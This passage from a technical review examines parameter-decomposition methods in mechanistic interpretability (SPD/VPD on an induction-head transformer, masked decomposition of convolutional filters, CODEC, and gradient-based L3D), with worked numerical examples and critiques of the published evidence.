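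The value matrix may treat groups of tokens differently. Or it may contain a single copying mechanism that the importance loss has split, much as SPD split the output matrix of the compressed-computation model when the penalty was too high. We can't tell which from the task, because it determines where the value matrix should be active but not how many parts it should have.

The other matrices are simpler partly because the head only has to recognize one special marker. An ordinary induction head has to work for any repeated token, so the first layer would have to pass on the identity of the previous token, and the second layer's queries and keys would have to compare token identities. These matrices would probably each need more than one subcomponent, for the same reason the value matrix does here.

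### How closely the outputs match

The subcomponents sum almost exactly to the original weights, with a mean squared error of $3\times10^{-9}$. When each mask is set to its subcomponent's causal importance, the KL divergence from the target model's output is about $10^{-4}$, whether SPD's matrices replace the originals all at once or one layer at a time. If the target model were certain of the right token, a divergence of this size would mean the decomposed model gave that token a probability of 99.99 percent.

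SPD needed fewer pieces to match the target's output than the usual low-rank alternative. For that baseline, Christensen and Riggs Smith split each matrix by singular value decomposition and deleted pieces one by one. At each step they tried removing the weakest remaining piece of each matrix, measured the effect on the output, and made the least harmful deletion. They stopped when the error would have exceeded a set tolerance. The comparison favours SPD somewhat, because the baseline has to keep or delete a piece for all texts and positions, whereas SPD can choose again at every token.

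A more serious concern is that fixing the masks at the causal importances can make the task easier in an attention layer. Suppose the target model gives three positions equal scores of 10, so each receives a third of the attention. If the importance function keeps the key at the second position and removes the other two, the scores become 0, 10 and 0, and the second position receives nearly all the attention. The importance function, which has its own attention layer, would then have located the marker instead of the model's keys doing so.

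Training with random masks as well should discourage this, but the results don't include the reconstruction loss under those masks. Bushnaq and colleagues add that no application of SPD had measured reconstruction under ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible, a test they consider necessary to establish mechanistic faithfulness.

### The first layer attends differently

The decomposed model's outputs match the target's, but its attention matches less closely in the first layer than in the second. The KL divergence between the target's attention and the decomposed model's is 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second. If the target put all its attention on one position, a divergence of 0.385 would mean that the decomposed model put 68 percent of its attention there, while 0.002 would mean 99.8 percent.

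This may be harmless. The first layer's query subcomponent is important almost only at the token after the marker. Fully removing it elsewhere makes attention uniform there, regardless of the target model's attention pattern, but this needn't affect the answer. Suppose the tenth token comes after the first marker and attends uniformly to the ten positions available to it. It then receives only a tenth of the marker signal, so the second layer can still distinguish it from the token that receives the full signal.

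However, the size of the divergence doesn't quite fit the simplest version of this account. If the target attended only to the preceding token at every position, replacing that with uniform attention would produce an average divergence of about 3.2. For the account to hold, the target's attention would already have to be fairly even at most positions. Alternatively, the decomposed model may also attend differently at the token after the marker, which would mean it performs the first step of the circuit less cleanly than the target. An average over the whole layer can't distinguish these cases, but measuring the divergence at that one token would.

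Identical attention wouldn't prove that the weights are right. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) describe what they call system drift, in which the directions written by the query and key matrices both rotate but still match each other. If both rotate by 30 degrees, the attention scores stay the same. Replacing one matrix at a time should expose this, because a rotated key would be paired with an unrotated query and the score would fall by 13 percent. But in a head that gives one position nearly all its attention, a drop in score from 20 to about 17 would barely change the output. In larger transformers, Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently found that the writing directions of query and key subcomponents were less reproducible than the others, which they take as a sign of remaining drift.

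### Is the circuit really known?

Christensen and Riggs Smith acknowledge that the ground truth is hard to establish even for a small transformer, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations. Because the model's weights were not set by hand, the expected circuit is inferred from the task and the architecture. The sudden drops in loss during training, which usually accompany the formation of induction heads, give it some support.

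*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) provides independent evidence that trained transformers learn circuits like this one. It compares a hand-constructed circuit with trained models on a related task. In the constructed circuit, one first-layer head copies the token one place back and another copies the token two places back. The trained models learned nearly the same attention patterns, and in each case the second layer attended to positions with matching context. This makes it more likely that the induction model uses the expected steps, but attention patterns don't determine how its weights should divide into subcomponents.

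Both the original training and the decomposition used the loss on the final token alone, because the rest of the text is random. This also helps to produce the clean table, since the first layer's query matters only at the token after the marker. In a language model, a head that attends to the preceding token may help with predictions throughout the text, so its subcomponents could be important at most positions.

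### Stricter tests

Testing on a transformer with hand-set weights would remove doubt about what the true circuit is. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable programs into standard transformers, partly to provide a ground truth for evaluating interpretability methods. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) calls benchmarks with circuits known by construction the clearest established source of ground truth for locating circuits. No parameter decomposition of such a transformer seems to have been published yet.

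For induction, one could give each token and each position its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The second layer's value matrix would consist of one piece for each of the 128 tokens, and copying a token would require exactly one piece. Researchers could compare the directions and lengths of SPD's subcomponents with those of the pieces, as they did for the superposition models, and measure reconstruction under random and damaging masks. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success because APD did worse on hand-set weights than on trained ones.

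Another option is to test the method on a circuit that other researchers have already worked out. *Weights Read and Write Features* uses a well-studied circuit in GPT-2-small, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. Its method found weight components for several of the known steps, including induction and the detection of repeated names, without training on labels from the circuit. But the method learns its components together with features of the activations and leaves out the ablation losses, so its success isn't evidence that SPD would also recover these steps.

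Vigouroux and Sharkey came closest to a stricter test of the ablation-based methods by training a transformer so that it had to learn the same mechanism twice. Their model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear layer. It receives a number from 1 to 15 and an equals sign, and has to copy the number. During training, they randomly switched off one attention layer or the other, so each had to learn to copy the number by itself. A correct account of the model should therefore include both copying mechanisms.

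The small transformer was decomposed with a variant of VPD that explains only the computation used on chosen inputs and puts the rest into a leftover component for each matrix. To check for missing mechanisms, each subcomponent was removed both from the full model and from a version containing only the active subcomponents. If removal does much more harm in the reduced model than in the full one, where it does little, something outside the active set must be able to take over. Many attention subcomponents showed this pattern, so much of the duplicate copying machinery had ended up in the leftover components.

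The minimality loss favors this outcome because keeping one copying mechanism incurs a smaller penalty than keeping two and produces the same output. The problem was unlikely to appear in the induction model, since each of its two steps depends on the only head in its layer.

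## How are components handled when the same filter acts at every image coordinate?

SPD and VPD split weight matrices, but a convolutional layer stores its weights as a set of small filters, so we first have to turn the filters into a matrix. We then treat each image patch like the vector at a token position in a transformer, and give each subcomponent a separate mask at every coordinate.

### From filters to a matrix

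A convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels has one filter per output channel. Each filter has a 3-by-3 grid of weights for every input channel, or 576 weights in total. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) flatten each filter into one row of a matrix. For this layer, that gives a 128-by-576 matrix $W$ with 73,728 weights. Each row corresponds to an output channel and each column to one entry of the image patch, such as the top-left value in channel 5.

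Let $a_{ij}$ list the 576 values of the patch at row $i$ and column $j$ in the same order. The layer's output at that coordinate is $Wa_{ij}$. A 32-by-32 image has 900 patches, so the whole layer multiplies $W$ by a 576-by-900 matrix with one patch in each column.

One could instead write the layer as a matrix with 115,200 rows and 65,536 columns that acts on the entire image at once. Nearly all of its 7.5 billion entries would be zero, and the rest would be copies of the same 73,728 weights. Praggastis and colleagues prefer the small matrix because it leaves the repetition in the patches and keeps the shared weights visible. The small matrix also suits parameter decomposition better, because a rank-one piece of the large matrix would usually treat different coordinates differently, so it wouldn't correspond to any possible setting of the layer's weights.

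### What a rank-one piece does to an image

A subcomponent $uv^\top$ of the small matrix is specified by 128 + 576 = 704 numbers. The vector $v$ has one entry for each value in the patch, so we can reshape it into a 3-by-3 filter with 64 channels. This filter detects a pattern in the patch, such as a vertical edge. The vector $u$ has one entry per output channel, which sets how much the subcomponent changes that channel when the pattern is present. For example, the subcomponent might add 0.8 to channel 3 and subtract 0.5 from channel 90 wherever the edge has strength 1.

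The subcomponent therefore works like a single 3-by-3 filter followed by 1-by-1 filters that spread its result over the output channels. Engineers already use this factorisation to make networks faster, and *Depth-wise Decomposition for Accelerating Separable Convolutions in Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) calls it channel decomposition. For speed, the first step should have fewer filters than the original layer, but parameter decomposition may need more.

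Some mechanisms need many subcomponents. For example, a layer that copies all 64 channels of the centre pixel unchanged has rank 64, like a larger version of the identity matrix in the superposition model.

How we arrange the weights also affects which filters count as simple. A 3-by-3 filter with one input and one output channel, and with ones along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has rank three as a grid but rank one when written as a row of nine numbers. In the row arrangement, every spatial pattern within a patch therefore counts as equally simple. That seems reasonable for a method that looks for mechanisms, since a diagonal line is no more complicated to detect than a vertical one.

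### Masks at every coordinate

Nobody seems to have published an SPD or VPD decomposition of a convolutional network. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe parameter decomposition as readily applicable to any architecture, and Goodfire makes the same claim for VPD, but neither tests it on convolutions. The documentation for Goodfire's *SPD* code lists support only for linear layers, embeddings and a transformer library's Conv1D layers. Despite its name, that Conv1D is the linear layer used in GPT-2, not a convolution over images. The closest published result is in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025), which applied the gradient-based method L3D to a convolutional network.

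The masked convolution is therefore an extrapolation from the transformer method, and so are the examples below with edges, pooling and borders. It keeps the same masks, which *Weights Read and Write Features* also writes out for VPD, but gives each one an image coordinate instead of a token position:

$$y_{ij}=\sum_c m_{c,ij}\,(v_c\cdot a_{ij})\,u_c$$

As before, only the masks $m_{c,ij}$ vary, each with its own causal importance and random number. A program could compute this in three steps:

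1. Slide each $v_c$ over the image as a filter, which gives one map of readings per subcomponent.
2. Multiply each map by its masks, coordinate by coordinate.
3. At each coordinate, multiply every masked reading by its $u_c$ and add up the results.

With 576 subcomponents, the layer in the example would need about 405,000 multiplications per coordinate instead of 73,728, or 5.5 times as many.

A one-dimensional example shows what the importances mean. The signal is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0), the filter is (-1, 0, 1), and a ReLU follows. The filter fits in four places:

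| Coordinate | Patch | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 0) | -1 | 0 | 0 |

The filter detects a rise in the signal and affects the layer's output at two of the four coordinates. At coordinate 1, a mask of 0.4 would lower the output from 1 to 0.4. At coordinate 3, the patch is perpendicular to the filter, so the output is 0 with or without the mask. At coordinate 4, the mask would change the value from -1 to -0.4, but the ReLU sets both to zero.

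A second output channel could have the opposite filter, (1, 0, -1), which detects a fall. Its outputs after the ReLU are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The layer's matrix would then have two rows, one the negative of the other, so its rank would be one. Singular value decomposition would return a single piece, which the layer needs at coordinates 1, 2 and 4. Parameter decomposition could also use two pieces with the same $v$, one for each output channel. The layer would need the first at coordinates 1 and 2, and the second at coordinate 4.

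SPD's importance loss is 3 in both cases, so it doesn't favour either. VPD's extra penalty on frequent use favours two pieces, which seems the better description if later layers use rises and falls for different purposes.

### One importance per image or one per coordinate?

If each subcomponent had one importance for the whole image, the rise detector in the example would get a 1, and we would not learn that half of its applications do nothing. A large image, like a long text, would also need almost every subcomponent somewhere.

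A single mask for the whole image can also hide computation that later cancels. Suppose the signal is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and the network averages the filter's outputs without a ReLU. The outputs are 1, 1, -1 and -1, which average to zero. Multiplying all four by the same mask leaves the average at zero, so the filter would seem unimportant. Separate masks could change the average, so under this stricter test the filter counts as important at all four coordinates.

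Separate importances can also overstate how complicated a mechanism is. If a subcomponent responds to the overall colour of a picture, the importance loss penalizes it at every coordinate, although one number would describe its use. A late layer with a 7-by-7 map would add 49 penalties for a single fact about the image, and an early layer with 900 coordinates could add 900. VPD doesn't have this imbalance between layers because a transformer has the same number of positions in every layer. For a convolutional network, researchers would have to decide whether to add up the penalties within each layer, which favours mechanisms in late layers, or average them.

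The reconstruction loss also changes, because an image classifier produces one set of class probabilities for the whole image. A subcomponent is therefore important at a coordinate only if it affects those probabilities. For example, an edge detector may respond strongly to a fence in the background but have zero importance there.

### Overlapping patches, pooling and borders

Neighbouring 3-by-3 patches share six of their nine pixels, so a layer often detects the same thing twice. In the worked example, the single rise in the signal produces an output of 1 at coordinates 1 and 2. Whether both uses of the filter matter depends on what the network does with those outputs.

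Many convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by pooling. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small region, so with regions of two, the outputs (1, 1, 0, 0) become (1, 0). The network can now lose the filter at coordinate 1 or at coordinate 2, but not at both. Either coordinate could count as important, but the importance loss favours keeping only one. Adding max pooling thus cuts the number of important coordinates from two to one, even though the layer's weights haven't changed, so a sparse map of importances doesn't always show every place where the pattern occurs.

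With average pooling, by contrast, the four outputs average 0.5, and removing the filter at either of the first two coordinates lowers the average to 0.25, so the filter remains important at both. On larger maps, each coordinate has little influence. If a subcomponent contributes 1 everywhere on a 7-by-7 map, removing it at one coordinate lowers the average by about 2 percent, but removing it everywhere lowers the average to zero.

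Separate random masks at each position are a weak test here. If all 49 importances are zero, the masks average about 0.5, and in 95 percent of draws their mean lies between 0.42 and 0.58. Training would almost never remove most of the subcomponent's total contribution. A classifier that needs only 30 percent of that contribution could work under these masks and still fail when the subcomponent is gone. Using the same random number for the whole map on some training steps would help, and so would VPD's masks, which are chosen to do as much damage as possible.

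Many layers surround the image with zeros to keep the feature map from shrinking, and these zeros can change a filter's output at the border. For a constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1), padding makes the first patch (0, 1, 1), so the rise detector outputs 1 although the signal has no rise. If later layers use that output, the detector is important at the border, and a faithful decomposition has to include it. Border coordinates make up 12 percent of a padded 32-by-32 map and 49 percent of a 7-by-7 map. Researchers who label subcomponents by the patches where they matter should therefore look at border coordinates separately.

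Shrinking feature maps also make importances harder to predict. VPD's importance function can join the vectors from all layers only because every layer has the same token positions. For a convolutional network, the function would have to rescale the maps or combine them in some other way. It would also need to use the whole image, because a distant object can determine whether a local edge affects the predicted class.

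### Earlier factorisations of filters

Researchers were splitting convolutional weights into simpler pieces long before parameter decomposition, often to make networks smaller. *Learning Low-rank Deep Neural Networks via Singular Vector Orthogonality Regularization* (2020) trains each layer as two consecutive layers built from its singular value decomposition, so that training can push singular values towards zero. If all the pieces are kept, the two layers can reproduce the original layer exactly.

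Praggastis and colleagues used the same decomposition for interpretation. They project a layer's activations onto the singular vectors and treat those with the largest singular values as the network's most important features. A single decomposition applies to all images and requires no training. But a large singular value means only that the layer amplifies a direction strongly. A direction with a small singular value can still determine the output on a rare kind of image, which SPD's causal importance is meant to detect.

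A second tradition used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a matrix as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries. Its components add without cancelling, which often makes them easier to interpret. The Circuits thread, a series of articles on the insides of image networks, used NMF. In one of these articles, *Visualizing Weights* (2021), Voss and colleagues argued for studying weights directly on the grounds that they are like a program's compiled instructions.

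Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item on another article in the series, describes how Petrov and colleagues (2021) used NMF to reduce the previous layer's channels to three factors for each neuron, which they displayed as red, green and blue. The resulting images showed horizontal bands in the final convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet, which doesn't average over the whole map at the end. Petrov and colleagues suggested that the bands are a learned way to keep information about vertical position. The weights alone were enough to reveal the bands, but the number of factors was chosen to match a screen's three colours and is not an estimate of how many mechanisms the layer has.

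*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) changes the network to use bilinear layers, which make each output a quadratic function of the input. This function can be split exactly into squared filter responses with positive or negative weights. The method found filters that respond to cheese in pictures of a maze, but it applies only to networks with bilinear layers.

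Like the singular value decomposition of the three-feature matrix, these methods mostly yield too few pieces to separate mechanisms in superposition. If the 128-by-576 layer detects 300 patterns in overlapping directions, its 128 singular vectors must each mix several of them. NMF with three factors mixes even more, and the bilinear method finds perpendicular filters for each output direction, so it can't separate overlapping ones either. More fundamentally, none of these factorisations uses the network's behaviour on particular images to choose the pieces. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that superposition makes weights hard to read directly, partly because each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context.

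### CODEC: splitting contributions instead of weights

A recent method for convolutional networks does take behaviour into account, but it decomposes the effects of hidden neurons and leaves the weights whole. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, call it CODEC and presented it at the ICLR 2026 conference. It works as follows:

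1. Choose one number to explain, normally the network's score for its top class.
2. Estimate how much each neuron in a layer contributes to that number, using integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual activations and multiplies it by the change in activation.
3. Add up the contributions over all coordinates, to get one value per channel.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder on these values, so that a few groups of channels, called modes, can rebuild the contributions for any image.

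Integrated gradients avoid one weakness of APD's attributions. In the earlier saturated softmax example, averaging the gradient over scores from 0 to 10 gives the right answer, because the contributions must add up to the total change in the output.

Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using 50,000 images. Contributions were sparser than activations, both across the image and across channels. This suggests that much of what a layer computes has little effect on the predicted class, which is encouraging for coordinate-dependent masks. The evidence is indirect, because even if individual contributions to the top score are small, removing some combinations of them could still change the network's output.

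They also used the modes to control the classifier. Removing 2 percent of the channels, chosen from the two modes most correlated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only those channels produced a network that could recognise just that class. Across classes, modes based on contributions identified such channels more reliably than modes based on activations.

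These removals affect whole channels at every coordinate. A channel may take part in several mechanisms, and removing it disables all of them, whereas a subcomponent could be removed from the channel's weights separately. Summing a channel's contributions over coordinates also loses information. If a channel contributes 0.6 at one coordinate and -0.5 at another, the total is 0.1, although both effects are large. This probably matters most in early layers, where Melander and colleagues found that a channel's positive and negative contributions tended to be similar in size. They can recover some of the spatial detail afterwards by mapping which pixels act through a mode. For example, two modes associated with violins highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands.

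The CODEC paper applies its method to a vision transformer, treating tokens as coordinates. Removing channels worked less well there than in convolutional networks. The paper suggests that summing over tokens may not be the best way to reduce the spatial dimension.

Another of their experiments, on three-layer convolutional models of the retina, suggests a possible test for parameter decomposition. The first two layers of these models have only eight channels each, so a decomposition would be small enough to inspect in full. Earlier work had found that the models' hidden units correlate highly with recordings from real retinal cells that were not used in training, so researchers could compare the subcomponents with what is known about those cells. But they couldn't tell from the recordings how the weights should be divided, so a network with filters set by hand would still be a clearer first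 test.

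## Can components be found from gradients instead of by removing parts?

APD uses gradients to choose components, then runs the network on the chosen ones to check that they reproduce the output. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduced local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) two months before the SPD paper. L3D does not include the second step. It looks for structure in the gradients themselves and never removes anything from the network during training.

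The idea comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. According to this theory, a large network's weights can move in many directions in parameter space without raising the loss. Chrisman and colleagues expect even more such directions for any small set of inputs, so they look for directions that matter a lot for some inputs and hardly at all for others.

### Decomposing the gradient

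L3D measures how changes to the weights move a sample's output towards or away from a reference output. Chrisman and colleagues considered three references: a uniform vector, the average output, and the output of another sample drawn at random. They chose the random sample's output because a uniform vector doesn't reflect what the outputs usually look like, and an average may not resemble any real output. The divergence $D$ between the two outputs is a normalised squared error in the toy models and the KL divergence in the real models.

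Training repeats these steps:

1. For each sample $x_i$ in a batch, pick another sample at random and use its output $y_r$ as the reference.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to the weights, at the target model's own weights $W_0$: $g_i=\nabla_W D(f(x_i,W),y_r)\big|_{W=W_0}$.
3. Multiply $g_i$ by a learned matrix $V^{\text{in}}$, which gives one strength for each direction.
4. Keep the largest 10 percent of the strengths, counted over the whole batch, and set the rest to zero.
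5. Multiply the remaining strengths by a second learned matrix, $V^{\text{out}}$, to get a reconstructed gradient $\hat g_i$.
6. Adjust both matrices to reduce the error $\|g-\hat g\|/\|g\|$, and rescale each column of $V^{\text{out}}$ to length 1.

The columns of $V^{\text{out}}$ are the directions, which Chrisman and colleagues call subnetworks.

The three-feature network $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx)$ shows why this can work. Take the input (1, 0, 0) and a reference output of (0, 1, 0), with the plain squared error as the divergence. Outputs 2 and 3 are negative before the ReLU, so they contribute nothing, and the gradient is

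$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With (0.5, 0, 0) as the reference, the 4 becomes a 2. The gradient's length changes, but it still points along the first column of $W$, so one direction can reconstruct both gradients. Inputs with only feature 2 or only feature 3 give gradients along the other two columns.

This fails when features overlap. For the input (1, 1, 0) and a reference of zero, the gradient is (1, 1.73) in each of the first two columns, which is 60 degrees from both features' directions. The best reconstruction from the three column directions leaves an error 87 percent as long as the gradient. So L3D can have a large reconstruction error even when it has found the right directions.

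### Low-rank directions for matrices and filters

To avoid APD's memory problem, L3D stores each direction in compressed form. It uses the Tucker decomposition, which writes a large array of numbers as a small core array multiplied by one matrix per index. For a convolutional layer, whose weights have four indices (output channel, input channel, row and column), a direction $v$ has the entries

$$v_{o,i,h,w}=\sum_{a,b,c,d}G_{a,b,c,d}\,U^{(1)}_{o,a}\,U^{(2)}_{i,b}\,U^{(3)}_{h,c}\,U^{(4)}_{w,d},$$

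where $G$ is the core. The size of the core limits the rank along each index separately. Filters therefore need no flattening into a matrix, and a direction can be simple in its channels while keeping full detail in its spatial pattern. For example, 120 one-channel filters of 5 by 5 have 3,000 weights. With a core of 12 by 1 by 5 by 5, a direction takes 1,791 numbers. The saving is larger for a 256-by-256 matrix, where a 25-by-25 core cuts 65,536 numbers to 13,425.

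### Why the directions need not add up

L3D reconstructs gradients, and its loss has no term for the size of the weights. Each direction has length 1 and an arbitrary sign, so the directions don't sum to the network. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count L3D as parameter decomposition but exclude it from the ablation-based group, whose components must sum to the target network's weights.

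An L3D direction describes the change in the weights that affects a computation, and this may not point the same way as the part of the weights that performs it. Suppose an input $x$ passes through a weight of 5 and then a weight of 2, so that the output is $10x$. The component that computes this is (5, 2). But the output changes by $2x$ for each unit added to the first weight and by $5x$ for each unit added to the second, so the gradient points along (2, 5). In the three-feature network, the two directions match because the same matrix encodes and decodes.

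This makes L3D's task easier in one respect, since it needs no masks or importance function and has no leftover to explain. But it drops the requirement of parameter faithfulness, which is meant to discourage splitting.

### Four toy models

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four small networks they trained themselves. They derived the expected subnetworks from the task, as in most tests of APD and SPD. Inputs were present about 5 percent of the time, and all four decompositions kept the top 10 percent of strengths.

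| Task | Expected subnetworks | Directions used | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce 5 features through 2 dimensions | 5 | 5, rank 1 | 19% |
| Mix 10 inputs linearly through 5 dimensions | 10 | 10, rank 1 | 6.4% |
| Mix 30 inputs that occur in groups of five | 6 | 8, rank 3 | shown only in a plot |
| Square each of 5 inputs | 5 | 5, rank 2 | 32% |

The first is the familiar superposition model, where L3D found one direction per feature. The encoding part of each direction was almost parallel to that feature's direction in the target. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19 percent error to interference between features, which fits the example above. They give no cosine scores for this model, so we can't directly compare L3D's accuracy with that of APD or SPD.

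The second model must return $Ax$, where the entries of $A$ are random numbers between 0 and 3. Each input now affects every output, so the weights leading to one output serve all ten inputs. L3D found a direction for each input. Multiplying the weights along each direction's path through the network gave estimates of the entries of $A$. Up to a scale factor, these estimates matched the true entries with an $r^2$ of 0.92.

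This score shows that L3D separated the inputs, but the values of $A$ may have come largely from the network's outputs rather than from any finer structure in its weights. The gradient for the decoding weights is the difference between the two outputs multiplied by the hidden activations. When only input $i$ is active and the reference is zero, that difference is proportional to column $i$ of $A$. Such pairs are common because about 60 percent of reference samples have no active input.

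The third model tests higher-rank mechanisms. Its 30 inputs form six groups of five, and the inputs in a group are always present or absent together. L3D had eight directions available and used six, as expected (although the paper's text mentions five groups at this point). Without the spare directions, training often got stuck at a poor solution.

Rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients almost as well as rank-five ones, so this model is a weak test of whether L3D can find a mechanism's rank. One likely reason is that all the inputs are positive. If the five strengths in a group are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, 80 percent of their squared length lies along the single direction in which all five are equal.

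The last network has four hidden layers of 10 neurons and uses the GELU, a smooth activation function similar to the ReLU. It squares five inputs between -1 and 1, and L3D again found one direction for each. Chrisman and colleagues think the 32 percent error is mostly due to the top-k setting, which allows an average of only half a direction per sample. But the error was 19 percent for the superposition model, which had the same number of features and directions and the same top-k setting. A better explanation for the difference may be that a curved function's gradient changes direction with the input, so inputs of 0.3 and 0.9 require different changes to the weights.

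They also varied the number of directions for this network. With three directions, L3D covered three of the five inputs. With 10 and 15, the error fell, each direction still served a single input, and a few more went unused. If only a few of the 15 were unused, some inputs must have had several directions each, which would be a form of splitting.

### Moving the weights along one direction

A direction that affects the outputs for only some samples when the weights move slightly may still affect others when the weights move further. To test this, Chrisman and colleagues changed the weights to $W+\delta v$ for one direction $v$ at a time and measured how the outputs changed on 1,000 inputs.

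In the superposition model, moving along the direction for feature 1 mostly changed the outputs of samples with that feature, and slightly changed those of samples with interfering features. Moving far enough switched the feature's computation off completely. In the three-feature network, this would happen at $\delta=-1$, when the first column of $W$ reaches zero. But L3D's directions have no meaningful length, so a researcher has to search for this value.

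The squaring network is a harder test because its loss landscape is more curved. Moving along one direction still changed the matching output a lot and the others only slightly. At larger distances the other outputs changed more, but still much less than the matching one. Moving along two directions at once changed the two matching outputs mostly independently.

These are the strongest results in the paper, because they test the directions away from the point where L3D computed its gradients. But they cover only two small networks, and the comparison is with unrelated outputs, not with other directions a researcher might have chosen. They also don't test whether the network still works without every direction that seems unused on an input, which SPD requires.

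### An attention layer in a story model

Chrisman and colleagues then applied L3D to TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on simple children's stories. They decomposed one attention layer into 100 directions, each with a 25-by-25 core for every matrix. The layer is in block 7 according to the paper's main text, but in block 4 according to its appendix. The appendix is probably right, since they describe choosing a middle layer and the model has eight layers. Training used 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each, and the reconstruction error was 40 percent.

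To find out what a direction does, they ranked predictions by its impact, which is the absolute size of the direction's strength averaged over 10 reference outputs. For the predictions at the top of the ranking, they listed the next tokens whose scores the direction changes fastest. Many of the lists are easy to describe:

- One direction mattered most after "Thank", where it affected the score of "you".
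- Another mattered after "Lily and", and mainly affected names such as Ben and Tom.
- A third completed stock phrases, with "head" after "shaking his" and "other" after "look at each".

The paper presents ten such directions as cherry-picked examples and then lists the full set. Chrisman and colleagues judge most of the full set interpretable, but they didn't use a scoring procedure or compare the directions with random ones. The stories repeat the same phrases constantly, so even a poor method might produce coherent lists. Some directions also appear to be duplicates. Two affect "day" after "From that", and at least five mostly concern "not" after a form of "do". These may play different roles in the layer, but five example texts per direction are too few to tell. The rankings use absolute values, so they don't show whether a direction raises or lowers a score.

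A more basic problem is that the gradient depends on what the model is about to predict. Two texts that both end in "Thank" have similar activations at that word and similar output probabilities, so they tend to have similar gradients in any layer. A direction for "Thank you" may therefore reflect the similarity of those samples more than a separate mechanism in this attention layer. Intervening on the weights could help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports such tests only for the toy models.

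L3D also doesn't show where in the text the layer did its work. If $a_t$ is the vector entering a weight matrix at position $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the sensitivity of the divergence to the vector leaving it, then

$$\nabla_W D=\sum_t \delta_t\,a_t^\top.$$

L3D decomposes the whole sum over positions. We can use a direction's strength to see that the direction matters for the name after "Lily and", but not whether the layer got that name from an earlier "Ben". Because $V^{\text{in}}$ acts linearly, researchers could compute each position's contribution to the strength afterwards, but the top-k step would still have chosen the directions based on the sum.

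### A block of an image classifier

For the convolutional test, Chrisman and colleagues used MobileNetV3-small, a compact image classifier, and 10,000 images from the CIFAR-100 dataset. They decomposed all the weights and biases of one block into 100 directions. The block contains several convolutions, including one with 5-by-5 filters. The paper's main text refers to block 4, but the appendix lists the weights of block 7.

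The reconstruction error was 23 percent, lower than for the transformer, but about 40 percent of the directions were unused and many of the others were harder to interpret. Chrisman and colleagues describe directions for certain animal faces, colours, backgrounds and objects. In the full list, one direction affects "folding chair" more than any other class in all ten of its top images. For another, the most affected class is always "killer whale" or "grey whale", and for a third it is "rock beauty", a tropical fish, in nine of the ten images.

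These are the class scores that respond most to a change in the weights, and they don't have to match what the pictures show. MobileNetV3-small normally sorts images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has its own 100 classes, and its pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they were unusual inputs for the network. If the researchers didn't enlarge them, block 7's feature map would have been only 2 by 2.

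The gradient sums the contributions from all coordinates, as it does for token positions, so each direction gets one strength per image. The edge filter described earlier has outputs that average to zero, so the gradient is perpendicular to the filter and L3D would miss it, as would a single mask for the whole image. Chrisman and colleagues suggest tracing the directions back to individual pixels, which might reveal shapes that a list of whole images doesn't.

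The two applications show that L3D can run on parts of real transformers and convolutional networks and find directions that affect recognisable groups of samples. They provide little evidence that these directions are the networks' mechanisms.

### The limits of a local picture

Like APD's attributions, L3D can miss the effects of large changes to the weights. Suppose one component adds 2 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 3. The total is -1, so the ReLU outputs zero and the gradient for both components is zero. L3D would find neither relevant, yet removing only the second would raise the output to 2. SPD would have to give the second component a causal importance of at least two thirds, because the output stays at zero only if enough of that component remains to cancel the first. Bushnaq and colleagues note this difference in the SPD paper, writing that SPD requires unused vectors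 to be removable all the way to zero, not just unimportant locally.

Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that L3D depends on local gradients being a good guide to larger changes. They find it somewhat surprising that this often works, and cite research that successfully used gradients to predict the effects of replacing a model's activations. They suspect this works because large networks have more parameters than they need, which would make the loss landscape flatter around the trained weights. A training method that packed computations more tightly might remove this advantage.

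They also hope that random reference outputs will average out the effects of curvature. This seems unlikely to help much. The gradient can be written as

$$\nabla_W D=\sum_o \frac{\partial D}{\partial f_o}\,\frac{\partial f_o}{\partial W},$$

and the reference appears only in the first factor. A different reference changes how much weight each output gets, but every gradient still comes from the same point, $W_0$. To learn about the landscape further away, L3D would need gradients at other settings of the weights, for example with some directions partly removed, which would bring it closer to the ablation methods.

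L3D may be more useful for changing a model. Chrisman and colleagues propose fine-tuning a network only along selected directions, or replacing the random pairs of samples with pairs chosen to isolate a behaviour, such as refusing a request. For these purposes, a direction needn't be a component of the original weights, as long as moving along it changes the intended behaviour and little else.

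## Are the parts that seem unused really unused?

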